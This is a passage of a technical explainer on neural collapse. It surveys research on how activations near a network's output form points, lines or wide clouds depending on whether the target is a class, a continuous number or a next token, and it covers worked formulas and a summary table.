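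Brandon and colleagues also added noise to the angles during training, which makes the right answer uncertain near a boundary. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an angle measured 15 degrees from a boundary has about a 23% chance of really being on the other side. The network's outputs closely matched these probabilities, and the hidden layer stretched distances less at the boundary. So a discrete target produces weaker clusters when the labels are uncertain.

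These are measurements on small networks. For the AND task, the researchers also derived that training a linear network strengthens only its weights on the sines. But a linear network cannot turn a continuous angle into discrete values, so the derivation does not cover the step that forms the clusters.

### Networks that output numbers

In neural collapse, a classifier's activations converge to equally spaced points, one per class. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a counterpart in networks that output numbers. They used three data sets from simulated robots, two from a driving simulator and one of faces labelled with ages. In a network with n outputs, the last-layer activations settled close to an n-dimensional subspace, which also contained the readout's weights. For age, n is 1, so the activations approached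 a straight line.

To explain this, the researchers used the unconstrained feature model, a simplification that treats the last layer's activations as numbers that training can set directly. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large activations and weights. Suppose the single target y has mean m and standard deviation σ. Unless the penalty is too strong, the best activations are

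h = k (y − m) e

where e is a fixed direction and k is the same for every input. The prediction is then

m + (1 − √c / σ) (y − m)

where c is the product of the penalty strengths for activations and weights.

If the six angles in the AND example were themselves the targets, and √c / σ were 0.1, the predictions would run from −67.5 to 67.5 degrees in equal steps of 27 degrees. Every gap, including the one across 0, would shrink by 10%.

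A continuous target therefore preserves the order and spacing of the values, but not necessarily the bends in the curve. According to the theorem, the activations are a linear copy of the targets, so the shape depends on how the target is written. If the target is the angle as a single number, the predicted shape is a straight line with its ends far apart. If the targets are the angle's cosine and sine, and the angles are spread evenly, the predicted shape is a circle.

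The proof requires the penalty. Without it, the model has infinitely many equally good solutions, and the activations can form any shape in directions that the readout ignores. In the experiments, collapse also disappeared without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Adding a small amount of weight decay brought it back. Too strong a penalty can erase a continuous variable. If the targets are uncorrelated and one has a variance below c, the model always predicts that target's mean.

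#### Earlier layers and overcompression

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in several layers before the output. One data set had four highly correlated measurements of how long a program takes to run on a graphics chip, and the collapsed layers used roughly one dimension instead of four. These results are observations, and the researchers leave a proof for the deeper layers to future work.

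Some researchers regard collapse as a sign that a network has learned the structure of its targets. However, in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that strongly collapsed networks had higher errors on new data across five simulated robot tasks. In one task with two targets, the collapsed activations lay along a curve within a plane, so they had only one dimension. A linear readout can only turn that curve into another curve, so the network cannot produce most combinations of the two outputs.

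The two papers may be describing different degrees of compression. Rangamani and Unal also found higher errors when weight decay was too high. But the 2024 theorem does not predict the curve, because a linear copy of two-dimensional targets would fill the plane. A network trained on a continuous target can therefore lose even the target's number of dimensions.

#### Ordered classes

Some targets are discrete but ordered, such as ratings from one to five. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that ordinal regression, which separates the classes with a series of thresholds, puts the class means on one line in order of rank. Ordinary classification treats every wrong answer as equally wrong, so it gives no such reason for the classes to stay in order.

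### Which case does a language model resemble?

A language model predicts the next token from a fixed list, so it seems to belong with the classifiers. If so, its classes are the possible next tokens, and the activations of all texts that continue with "Tuesday" fall in one cloud.

Wu and Papyan (2024) explain in *Linguistic Collapse* why these clouds cannot collapse completely. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the class means cannot all be equally far apart. Some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually ends after a few passes through the data. The same text can also have different continuations. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, over half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. Identical text produces identical activations, so the activation after "Once upon a time"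 belongs to the comma's cloud and to the clouds of other tokens.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models of up to 205 million parameters on these stories. With more parameters and more training, the clouds became tighter by Wu and Papyan's measure, and the clouds' centres spread more evenly over a sphere. The models also more often predicted the token whose mean was nearest. But the readout's weights did not line up with the class means the way they do in neural collapse.

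#### A measure that depends on scale

The finding about tighter clouds is less secure than it seems. For two tokens whose clouds have root-mean-square radii r₁ and r₂ and centres a distance D apart, Wu and Papyan calculate

V = ( r₁² + r₂² ) / ( 2 D⁴ )

Doubling all activations multiplies the numerator of V by 4 and the denominator by 16, so V falls to a quarter of its value even though the shape stays the same. Wu and Papyan also found that the class means grow longer with model width and training, which could account for part of the fall in V. The agreement with the nearest-mean rule is better evidence, because uniform rescaling does not change which mean is nearest.

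*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure with the same extra power of distance created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the work. With D² instead of D⁴, models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed no consistent trend.

The average cosine between class means is also a poor test for collapse. Under collapse, seven class means are equally spaced in six dimensions, and every pair has a cosine of −1/6. For seven points evenly spaced around a flat ring, the cosines are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, but their average is also −1/6. Abrahao proves that the average depends only on the number of points when they have equal lengths and a mean of zero. Collapse and a ring differ in how much the cosines vary, which Papyan and colleagues measured in image classifiers.

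#### Why the clouds stay wide

Abrahao divided the variance in a late layer of 14 language models into three parts. In 13 of the models, differences among contexts with the same next token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance, differences between tokens of the same broad category for 4% to 13%, and differences between categories for 4% to 12%. In GPT-2 XL, differences among contexts with the same next token accounted for 69%. Contexts that share a next token therefore form a very wide cloud.

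Some of this width is unavoidable. If one context makes "Monday" likely and another makes "Tuesday" likely, the readout must receive different activations. For a choice between two tokens, Abrahao proves that the mean squared distance S of the activations from their centre satisfies

S ≥ 16 q (1 − q) I / R²

where q is the average probability of one of the tokens, I is the information that context gives about the choice, and R is the largest allowed length of the difference between their readout weights. Suppose the tokens are equally common, each context favours one of them by 90% to 10%, and R is 1. Then I is 0.37 and S must be at least 1.5. The network actually needs an S of at least 4.8 to produce these probabilities, so the bound is loose. For more than two tokens, the result is still a conjecture.

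#### Discrete tokens, continuous probabilities

A language model's target is better described as a set of probabilities than as a single label. These probabilities can vary continuously, even though tokens are discrete. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), the positions of words and contexts depend on which words can follow which contexts, so contexts with similar continuations need not be equally far apart.

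This helps explain why a model that outputs tokens can have a path near its output. When the mean of a series of numbers rises from 500 to 510, the probabilities of hundreds of number tokens change slightly. Sarfati and colleagues, who found that Llama's beliefs about such series form curved surfaces, could also use their linear classifier's readout directions for means of 300 and 400 to estimate the direction for 350. This is evidence of continuity between the sampled values, but only in the directions used to read the activations, not in the activations' positions.

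Sentences usually name one weekday, so intermediate probabilities may be much rarer for weekdays than for inferred means. That could be why the contrast between weekdays grows across Llama's layers while the inferred means form a curve. If so, the shape depends on how often training rewards intermediate outputs, not on whether the vocabulary is discrete. No experiment has compared the two cases directly by training the same model with different proportions of ambiguous text.

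### Proofs and exceptions

The table separates what researchers have proved from what they have observed in trained networks. A "simplified model" is one in which training can set the activations directly.

| Target | Shape in the last layer | Proof | Observed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered classes of equal size | Equally spaced points | Simplified model | Image classifiers |
| One continuous number | Straight line | Simplified model with a penalty | Networks for age and driving speed |
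| Several continuous numbers | Linear copy of the targets | Simplified model with a moderate penalty | Robot and driving networks, in part |
| Next token | Wide clouds | Minimum width, for a choice between two tokens | 14 language models |

The simplified model leaves out the input, so only the target and the penalty can affect the shape, which makes it a weak test of whether the target matters more than the input. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) includes the input, but covers only shallow networks and data whose classes already point in clearly different directions. In this setting, activations of one class end up pointing the same way, but their lengths may differ, so length could still encode a continuous variable.

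The input can also affect the shape temporarily. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on combinations such as a dark red shade and a small circle. The eight labels included "red circle" and "red square", which have nothing in common as targets. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape moved closer together. Much later, especially in larger models, the labels approached equal spacing, although the grouping by colour and shape could remain visible in earlier layers.

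Real language models follow a different course. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between broad categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to about 6%. It later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes Abrahao examined. The shape near the output therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the target.

Even in classifiers, the clouds may not shrink in every sense when the collapse score falls. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained image classifiers with six hidden layers and found that a topological measure of variation within classes rose as the standard score fell. The standard score measures variation within classes relative to the distance between them. If the clouds doubled in radius while their centres moved 20 times as far apart, a ratio of squared distances would fall to a hundredth of its original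 value.

Two results from larger networks are also hard to attribute to the training target. The robot controller MolmoBot outputs movements, but its activations form separate clusters for the stages of a task. The demonstrations it learned from may already fall into those stages, so the clusters may come partly from the data. In Llama, the steps between days remained when Gupta and colleagues left out the seven weekday tokens, so the choice among those tokens can't fully explain the steps.
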